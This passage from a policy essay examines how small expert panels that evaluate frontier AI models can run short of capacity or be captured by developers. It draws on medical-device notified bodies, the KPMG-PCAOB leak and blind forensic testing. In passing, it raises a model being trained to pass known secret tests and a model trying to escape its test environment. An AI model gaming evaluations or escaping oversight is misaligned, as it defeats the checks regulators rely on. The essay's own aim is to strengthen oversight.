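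A short window is especially hard on part-time experts. To fit 30 expert-days into one working week, a panel needs six people at once. Suppose each expert has a 25% chance of being free in a given week. If all 30 are eligible, the chance of finding six is about 80%. If ties rule out half of them, it falls to 15%. With a three-week window, the panel would need only two people at a time. A panel can have enough days over the year and still miss most of its deadlines, so an agreement with a developer should set a minimum window as well as a total amount of time.

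### The wait for medical device certificates

Europe's notified bodies show what happens when a law suddenly gives a limited group of reviewers more work. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices required manufacturers to get new certificates for products already on sale. By the end of February 2026, manufacturers had filed 31,902 applications and the 52 notified bodies designated under the regulation had issued 18,010 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). Most of the bodies took 13 to 18 months to issue a new certificate for a manufacturer's quality system, and 41% took more than 18 months when the certificate also covered a product.

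The gap between the two totals is an imprecise measure of the backlog because it includes 9,724 applications to change existing certificates, and because one application can lead to several certificates. Manufacturers also cause much of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the files they received were complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that, in an earlier round of the survey, applications spent 58% of the process with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body. In the December 2025 round, 48 of the 52 bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that they were taking new clients, and the same number said that manufacturers had asked to submit their technical files late.

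Notified bodies cited a shortage of staff as their reason for refusing an application only 30 times, compared with 131 times for incomplete files. But an overloaded reviewer who is paid for each job has more reason to accept the work and do it slowly or less carefully than to refuse it.

The survey can't rule out that reviewers examined each file less closely. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the number of certificates rose by almost half, from 12,177 to 18,010, while the number of staff who assess devices grew by only 0.2% in the second half of 2025. Reviewers may also have become faster with practice, and some of the bodies changed how they count. Only repeat checks like those in Gujarat could distinguish between these explanations.

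The work is also spread unevenly, which a total doesn't show. Of the 41 notified bodies in Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each and 33 had issued fewer than 300. Of the 4,897 full-time equivalent staff who assess devices across Europe, 854 have relevant clinical expertise. If one of the largest bodies lost a few specialists, many manufacturers would have to wait.

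The AI Act will add to this work. From August 2, 2028, notified bodies that certify a medical device containing high-risk AI will also have to check it against the AI Act, and they may first need a new designation. Team-NB, which represents the reviewers, says governments may not be able to start designating notified bodies until early 2027, and it expects bottlenecks as the deadline approaches. It had already warned in 2025 that a shortage of reviewers could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI (Taylor, 2025, *Notified bodies highlight issue that could ‘massively hinder’ AI regulation*). The reviewers gain from simpler designation rules, but the timetable doesn't depend on Team-NB's opinion. Companies such as TÜV SÜD and BSI have been training or recruiting people for the AI Act, in BSI's case since 2021, so the shortage may be smaller than Team-NB fears.

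### Thirty-six people in Brussels

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand documents from the developers of the most advanced models, request access to the models and evaluate them. A few days earlier, Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* reported that the unit that evaluates the models had 36 people. Other counts cover different groups. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that two of the AI Office's units had a total of 71 people and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gave the Commission's own figure of 40 people working on AI safety.

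Whether 36 people are enough depends on how thorough each evaluation has to be. Suppose 24 of them each spend 200 days a year on hands-on evaluation, for a total of 4,800 days. At 30 days per evaluation, they could do 160, enough to test 32 models in each of the five areas that the Scientific Panel is working on. If each evaluation took 500 days, as Apollo's assignment at OpenAI did, they could do nine. The unit can check many models lightly or a few in depth, but it also has to spend time on enforcement, which includes reading replies to requests for information. The office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

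Outside estimates of the staff needed are higher. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared audits in nine areas, such as aviation and nuclear security, and concluded that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. They call their estimate a rough first approximation, and they looked at how regulators are organized rather than how well those regulators perform. Both figures suggest that the Commission started with far fewer people than it will eventually need, though neither shows that 36 will fail.

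The Scientific Panel hasn't taken on much of the workload yet. In late November, it was still deciding what its first work would cover, according to the European Commission.

### When the inspected company hires the inspectors

People who leave a panel may take confidential information with them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of US audit firms, found in September 2014 that 46% of the KPMG audits it had inspected were deficient, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). Partners in KPMG's national office tried to improve that result, partly by recruiting people from the PCAOB.

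One recruit was a PCAOB supervisor who, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, copied confidential inspection files before he left. Soon after joining KPMG, he told a partner there which of the firm's banking clients the PCAOB planned to inspect in 2015. A second PCAOB employee sent him more material and later joined KPMG herself. The SEC says a third, still at the PCAOB, then leaked inspection plans to her in 2016 and 2017. KPMG used the lists to review the paperwork for audits that inspectors were about to see.

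KPMG's $50 million penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The PCAOB (2022) later fined the firm's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved.

The scheme could work even if every inspector who visited KPMG was honest, because the firm knew in advance where they would look. Similarly, an AI developer could hire someone who knows a panel's secret test questions. Even if the new employee stole nothing, remembering which skills the test covers could be enough to train a model to pass it.

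To make such knowledge less valuable, a panel should choose its sample of a developer's records at the last moment, after the developer has submitted a copy it can no longer alter. The panel should also replace some of its secret questions whenever someone who has seen them leaves, although writing new ones takes expert-days too.

There seems to be no published count of evaluators who have moved to AI developers. Individual cases run in both directions. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR, and a METR evaluator discussed a job with Anthropic. Anyone who keeps a table of the pool could produce a count by updating it every year and noting where people went. Even modest losses matter in a small field. If the pool of 30 biologists loses three people and gains one each year, 20 remain after five years, and they can do ten evaluations instead of 15.

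### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period between serving on a panel and working for a company it judges means that panelists can't expect an immediate job there, and that any confidential information they hold has time to go out of date. It would have delayed the PCAOB employees' moves to KPMG, but it might not have stopped the third employee from leaking, since that employee was still at the PCAOB.

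The waiting period also reduces the pool's capacity. If three people a year leave developers to become evaluators, making each wait 12 months removes 45 expert-days a year, or one and a half evaluations. Limits on later jobs may also reduce expertise. In a 2011 study of US state utility commissioners, Marc Law and Cheryl Long found that commissioners in states with such limits were less likely to go on to private-sector jobs, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. States with these laws may differ in other ways, so the laws may not be the cause.

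Paying departing evaluators to wait would help. At a hypothetical $200,000 each, paying three of them for a year would cost $600,000, the same as one evaluation in the earlier levy budget. That is good value if it keeps people willing to serve.

Developers may want waiting periods to protect trade secrets, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests putting them in evaluators' contracts for this purpose. If such a clause stopped evaluators from assessing a rival for a year, as well as from working for one, someone who assessed one developer in January couldn't assess a rival until the following year. That would leave too few evaluators available in a small pool, so the clause should cover employment only.

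### Spending less time on low-risk systems

Stein and colleagues advise public institutes to put the most critical audits first. Suppose eight of the 20 releases are new models that get the full 30 expert-days each, and 12 are minor updates that get ten each. The audits then take 360 of the pool's 450 expert-days, which leaves 90 for incidents. But if the same half of the pool always has ties, only 225 expert-days remain, fewer than the 240 that the new models need.

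The weak point is deciding which updates count as minor. The developer knows most about the change and has a reason to play it down, as the FAA learned when Boeing extended MCAS. The panel should therefore decide for itself, and should fully evaluate two of the 12 updates, chosen at random. This would take another 40 expert-days, but no developer could count on a light review.

The EU is considering a form of triage for medical devices. Certificates now expire after five years, and the Commission has proposed replacing the expiry date with periodic reviews in proportion to risk (Taylor, 2026, *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance*). Team-NB, a group of notified bodies, has asked for changes because it fears that lighter monitoring of devices already on sale could endanger patients (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Notified body group raises safety concerns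 about targeted MDR, IVDR revision*). Its members earn money from reviews, but they also see problems that manufacturers don't advertise. Removing the expiry date would also make it easier for busy reviewers to keep postponing a review.

### Paid time and training

The simplest remedy is to pay for more time. The biologists' 450 days are about what two full-time employees work in a year, and the 150 days they lack are less than one full-time job. A panel that relies on 30 people's spare time could make up the missing days by hiring one of them full-time, or by paying universities to release ten of them for an extra 15 days each.

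A biologist who joins the panel full time stops doing the laboratory work that keeps their knowledge current and comes to depend on the panel for a salary. Paying several people by the day avoids both problems and lets the panel keep using people with different ties.

Training enlarges the pool, but it makes the shortage worse at first because the trainers are the same overworked experts. If each of five trainees takes up ten days of an experienced evaluator's time, the panel loses 50 expert-days this year and gains 75 each year after that. An exhausted panel will be tempted to put training off, so it needs its own budget, which nobody can spend on urgent cases.

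### Shared tools and AI assistance

Shared testing tools save evaluators from each having to build their own. Stein and colleagues mention Inspect, software for running model evaluations that a British government institute developed and released for anyone to use. If such tools cut the time an evaluation takes by a quarter, all 20 evaluations would fit into 450 days. But evaluators who use the same tests miss the same problems, and developers learn what those tests measure, so sharing the software that runs the tests is safer than sharing the questions.

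AI can save more time than that, and notified bodies already use it, according to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*. But the best tool for checking a developer's model may be another model from the same developer, as in METR's Hugging Face inquiry. A panel can reduce its dependence on the developer by using a competitor's model, or one it can run on its own computers, and by testing its AI assistant on records with planted flaws.

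People should also reread a random sample of the items the AI doesn't flag. Suppose an AI sorts 10,000 log entries, and a person rereads a random 200 of those it marked harmless and finds nothing wrong. The panel can then be about 95% confident that at most 1.5% of the entries marked harmless are harmful, but that could still be nearly 150 entries. If one missed entry could show that a model had tried to escape its test environment, a sample of 200 is too small. People would have to reread more entries, so the AI would save less time than it seemed to.

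### A right to refuse or delay

All these remedies can fall short, so a panel needs the right to turn work away. It could announce each January that it has room for 15 evaluations, three for each developer. Developers would then have to decide which releases matter most, and might combine small ones. The panel should also be able to stop an evaluation partway through if the developer's files are incomplete. Most notified bodies say their clients usually submit incomplete files.

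The right is of little use unless the law specifies what happens to a system that nobody has evaluated. In 2023, after it became clear that notified bodies couldn't recertify Europe's medical devices in time, the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk, and let older devices stay on sale in the meantime. That was reasonable, because patients depended on those devices and hospitals had years of experience with them. A new AI model has no such record, and the public can usually keep using the previous one until the new one is evaluated. By default, a high-risk model should therefore not be released before it is evaluated, and a missed deadline should never count as approval.

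A panel could misuse this right, or a government could underfund the panel and in effect impose a moratorium that no legislature voted for. Developers could fairly complain if a safe model waited a year for evaluation. The panel should publish its queue with the reason for each delay, and a wait of more than, say, 90 days should automatically release money from the evaluation fund to pay for more expert time. Developers would then have a reason to support a larger pool, since they would lose sales whenever it was too small.

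## Checking whether a panel has been captured

A panel with enough money, time and evidence may still favor one company, and people it rules against will often accuse it of doing so. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose complaints about capture in AI policy serve their own interests, and warn that such accusations can be premature while people are still debating the rules. There therefore has to be a way to test an accusation, which is hard when a panel makes only a few decisions a year.

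### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things. The first is a *defeasible* account of the public interest, one specific enough that evidence or argument could refute it. The second is a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's. The third is deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

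For the first element, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using the purpose of the law behind an agency. If a law requires a panel to reject any medical tool that misses more than 5% of tumors, a reviewer can check the panel's decisions against that figure, and a critic can argue that 5% is too lax. A standard like "the panel should keep patients safe" is too vague, because almost any decision could be made to fit it.

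To show that a panel's decisions have shifted, a reviewer has to know what the panel would otherwise have decided. The reviewer can compare an old panel with its earlier record, but a new panel has no record, so the reviewer needs an outside comparison.

The third element is the hardest to prove. Carpenter and Moss say the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the US airline business, comes closest of any American case to meeting their standard, but they find the proof incomplete even there. They accept that such a high standard will miss some real capture.

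Proof of capture is the right standard for accusing a company or dismissing a panel's members, but it is too high for deciding whether to investigate, because a reviewer has to investigate to collect that proof.

### Why friendly decisions and ties are not enough

A company can benefit from a decision because the panel made a mistake, the company's system was good, or the public happened to want the same thing. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

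Bribery at the Minerals Management Service was a crime, but it doesn't show that the drilling industry set the agency's policy. The agency oversaw offshore drilling in the United States before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. It looked like an obvious case of capture because it had documented bribery, its officials accepted excessive gifts, and it put energy production first. But Christopher Carrigan, whose study the New Rambler Review summarizes, found broad public support for that priority. If he is right, honest officials might have opened the same areas to drilling.

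It also helps to check what the industry asked for. In 1927 federal regulators decided not to open more radio frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers took this as a favor to existing stations that wanted no competitors. Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the records and found that broadcasters had been divided, and that some had been the strongest supporters of expansion.

A document that looks damaging may be weak evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission, because the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view. Writers have quoted this letter for decades as evidence of capture. As Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected capture. A leaked message in which an AI developer calls a panel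 "friendly" would be weak evidence for the same reason.

Career ties are also weaker evidence of capture than they look. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied Australian nursing home inspectors in *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) and found three separate attitudes that might be called capture: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with homes' problems in meeting standards, and not being tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Those who hoped for an industry job were more likely to identify with the industry and sympathize with the homes. But neither the attitudes nor the career ties explained much about how toughly inspectors enforced the rules.

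The study also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave. An agency can therefore become more lenient without anyone in it changing their mind, and a reviewer who looks only at current members will miss this. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation rather than on a person's employment history, and that restricting job moves is a flawed policy. Their conclusion about job moves goes too far for AI panels, where a waiting period between jobs also protects secret test questions.

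Zheng's *The revolving door* describes a growing body of research that finds either no conclusive capture effect from such job moves or more aggressive regulation. One explanation is that officials who want an industry job regulate strictly to show their skill. But sponsor-only ties did predict favorable votes in the largest FDA study, so a tie is a good reason to examine a panel's decisions, though it can't replace that examination.

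### What seven people's votes can show

The obvious test is to compare the votes of members with and without ties. Suppose untied members favor the company 52% of the time and tied members 63%. These rates are assumed, but the gap is about as large as the one in that FDA study. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a reviewer needs roughly this many votes from each group:

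(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.52 × 0.48 + 0.63 × 0.37) / (0.63 − 0.52)² ≈ 313

Seven members who each vote six times a year cast 42 votes a year, so collecting 626 votes would take about 15 years if half of them came from members with ties. If only two of the seven had ties, it would take about 18 years. After two years, the test could reliably detect only a jump from 52% to about 80%. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore very weak evidence that a small panel has not been captured.

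The calculation also treats the votes as independent, although the tied group may consist of two people, one of whom is lenient with everybody. More votes from those two would show more precisely how they vote, but not why. Pooling several panels would bring in more people, but the panels may have been asked differently worded questions. Daval and colleagues found that the wording of the same regulatory question varied substantially between FDA committees, which may have influenced their votes.

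### A second panel

A reviewer can learn more from each decision by giving the same file to a second panel that doesn't know the first one's verdict. Some disagreement is normal. In 2014 NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same 166 papers. They disagreed on 43 (26%), and according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% when the conference repeated the experiment in 2021. Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35%.

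Choosing papers for a conference with limited space differs from judging safety, but these figures suggest that not every disagreement between panels is a sign of capture. The direction of the disagreements is more informative. If neither panel leans toward a company, each should be the more favorable one in about half of the disagreements about its systems. If there are six disagreements, the probability that the first panel is more favorable in all of them by chance is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

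The second panel has to record its view before it talks to the first. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory independent of the police, sometimes hides the first firearms examiner's conclusions from the second. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the two examiners initially disagreed in eight of 40 such cases. They resolved every disagreement through discussion, so anyone who saw only the final reports would have thought they always agreed.

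A second panel can't detect a bias it shares with the first, which is a serious problem if both come from the same thirty people. It can't detect that a developer left something out either, because it reads the same file. The check also takes a lot of expert time. If seven people each spend two days on a file, and the panels disagree about as often as the NeurIPS committees did, getting six disagreements takes about 24 files and 336 expert-days. In a small field, it makes sense to check a few files a year and to recruit the second panel abroad or from a neighboring discipline.

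### Planted cases

A reviewer can also test a panel with a case whose correct answer the reviewer already knows. The Houston laboratory has tested its own sections this way since 2015. Staff from outside the testing sections prepare evidence, such as blood with a known alcohol level, and submit it as if it came from the police. The target is 5% of each section's workload. By the end of 2018 the laboratory had completed 901 of these tests without an unsatisfactory result.

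Secrecy matters because people may work differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors, in both directions, on disguised samples than on declared ones. But tests are hard to disguise. Houston's analysts recognized 51 of them, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat and one because a gun "smelled familiar." The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess, to learn how to disguise tests better.

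A panel can also be biased without making any outright errors. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covered 51 planted cases and found no false matches and no false exclusions. But examiners answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the pairs that came from the same gun and 74% of the pairs that came from different guns. The laboratory accepts that answer, partly because it had deliberately made some of the evidence hard. Still, the examiners were much less willing to rule a gun out than to match it. An AI panel captured by one company could similarly avoid outright errors but call the evidence "insufficient" whenever it evaluated a rival's safe model. A reviewer should therefore count such answers separately for each company.

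Planted cases can reveal that a panel's work is bad more easily than they can reveal why. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators at the US Government Accountability Office made up a surgical device and asked three private boards that review medical research on people to approve a study of it. The first board approved the study seven to none and called the device "probably very safe." Someone at the second board called the proposal "junk," and a member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board." The first board hadn't checked a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, and none of the three questioned the lead researcher's forged medical license. The first board advertised its speed, so commercial pressure may have contributed to the approval, but its members may simply have been careless.

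Undercover reporters in Europe learned more about motives because they talked to the evaluators. They invented a hip implant based on a recalled one and presented it to 14 notified bodies. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) says they got the design accepted despite potentially toxic levels of metal reported in the file. An official at a Czech notified body told them that the organization was on the side of manufacturers, not patients. This is closer to evidence of capture than a wrong verdict is, but one official's remark doesn't show how the whole organization makes decisions.

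A reviewer can separate favoritism from carelessness by planting similar flaws in files from different companies. In a hypothetical test, a panel catches nine of ten flaws in the files of smaller developers but only three of ten in those of the largest one. If the panel treated all files alike, a gap at least that wide in the largest developer's favor would occur about 1% of the time. A test with twenty planted flaws can therefore reveal strong favoritism but would miss mild favoritism.

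The materials can be cheap. Houston spent about $29,000 on supplies for its toxicology tests in 2018 and very little in its other sections. But Hundl and colleagues estimate that a program needs at least two full-time staff. Stings can also do damage. The board that approved the fake device later announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Applied Clinical Trials reported that the board's head complained that the investigators had broken Virginia law by forging the license.

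An AI panel can avoid that dispute if its members agree in the founding rules to be tested without knowing when. They would too easily recognize a fake developer in a field with only five real ones, so it is better for the reviewer to alter test reports in a real company's routine updates. The law would have to let the reviewer do this without warning the company, and the reviewer would have to reveal the test before the panel's decision took effect.

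### Incidents, dissents and refused requests

Later incidents can show whether a panel approved systems it should have stopped. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue after release and to use incident reports, which would provide the necessary data with little extra work. But serious incidents are rare. Suppose each approval has a 2% chance of leading to a serious incident if the panel is sound and a 6% chance if it is captured. After 50 approvals, the sound panel has about an 8% chance of three or more incidents, and the captured panel has about a 19% chance of one or none. A reviewer who judged the panels by their incidents could easily confuse them.

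Smaller failures are more useful for this check because they happen more often. For each system it approves, a panel could estimate the chance that users will get around the safeguards within a year, and a reviewer could later compare those estimates with what happened. This comparison can't show that a panel was too strict, because a system that nobody releases causes no incidents. The reviewer also has to judge each decision by what the panel knew at the time. Otherwise, the reviewer may mistake an accident the panel couldn't have foreseen for a risk it hid.

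Written dissents show whether a member raised a problem before the panel approved a system, and how the majority replied. They take a few hours to write. They reveal nothing if all the members share a blind spot, or if anyone who might object has left or stays silent. If members also write down their first judgments, a reviewer can see when opinions changed, for instance after a private briefing from the developer. The reviewer should also have access to the sealed votes.

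A log of refused requests can reveal that a developer is steering a panel by controlling its evidence, which the other checks miss. Each entry needs only the date, the request, and the reason for the refusal. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the verification record list everything the evaluator didn't review and how that limits the conclusion. A panel that has learned not to ask will have no refusals to log, so the reviewer should compare its requests with the developer's full index of tests. The log should also record what developers ask of the panel, such as a new deadline or a change of wording, because those requests may be the only evidence of why the panel shifted.

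### A review of one panel

A hypothetical panel of seven has spent three years judging AI tools that look for tumors in chest scans. The law requires tools to find at least 95% of tumors, including on the older scanners that small hospitals use. A newspaper accuses the panel of favoring the largest vendor.

The reviewer should come from outside the field. Carpenter thinks inspectors general, who investigate US agencies from within, have suitable powers but may be too busy. Carpenter also thinks universities increasingly depend on money from companies and government. In this case, the government appoints a retired auditor. The auditor hires a statistician and recruits a second panel of radiologists from abroad with no ties to the vendor. The second panel rejudges 24 old files, half of them the vendor's.

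| What the reviewer learns | Other explanations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The panel approved 14 of the vendor's 15 tools and 21 of 30 from its rivals | The vendor's tools may be better, and a gap this wide has about an 8% chance of being luck | Warning sign |
| Three members once consulted for the vendor, and declared it | Large companies hire prominent experts | Warning sign |
| A former member joined the vendor a year after leaving | Ordinary career move | Warning sign |
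| The second panel would reject five of the vendor's 12 tools, all of which the first panel approved | The second panel may be stricter, but its three disagreements about rivals' tools went both ways | Finding: the panel leaned toward the vendor |
| All five tools miss too many tumors on older scanners, and the panel approved them after it stopped asking for those results | The old test may have been unreliable, but the radiologists found it sound | Finding: decisions moved away from the legal task |
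| The log shows that the vendor asked the chair to drop the test, and the panel adopted the vendor's wording over two dissents | The vendor may have had a good argument, but the file contains none, and the chair hid the request from the other members | Finding: the vendor caused at least part of the shift |

The last three rows together meet the standard. The change lasted 18 months and affected several approvals, so it was more than one bad decision. But this is what Carpenter and Moss call *weak capture*, in which the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. The panel kept nine of the rivals' tools off the market, and nothing suggests that those rejections were wrong. The government should restore the test, have the five tools reexamined and remove the chair for hiding the request. Dismissing all seven members would also remove the two who objected.

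Without the log, the reviewer could show that the panel leaned toward the vendor but not that the vendor was responsible. That would still justify restoring the test and reexamining the tools, since patients face the same danger whatever the cause, but not punishing anyone. The first three rows alone would justify only the review, because a government that wanted to get rid of an inconvenient panel could easily find evidence like that in almost any small field.
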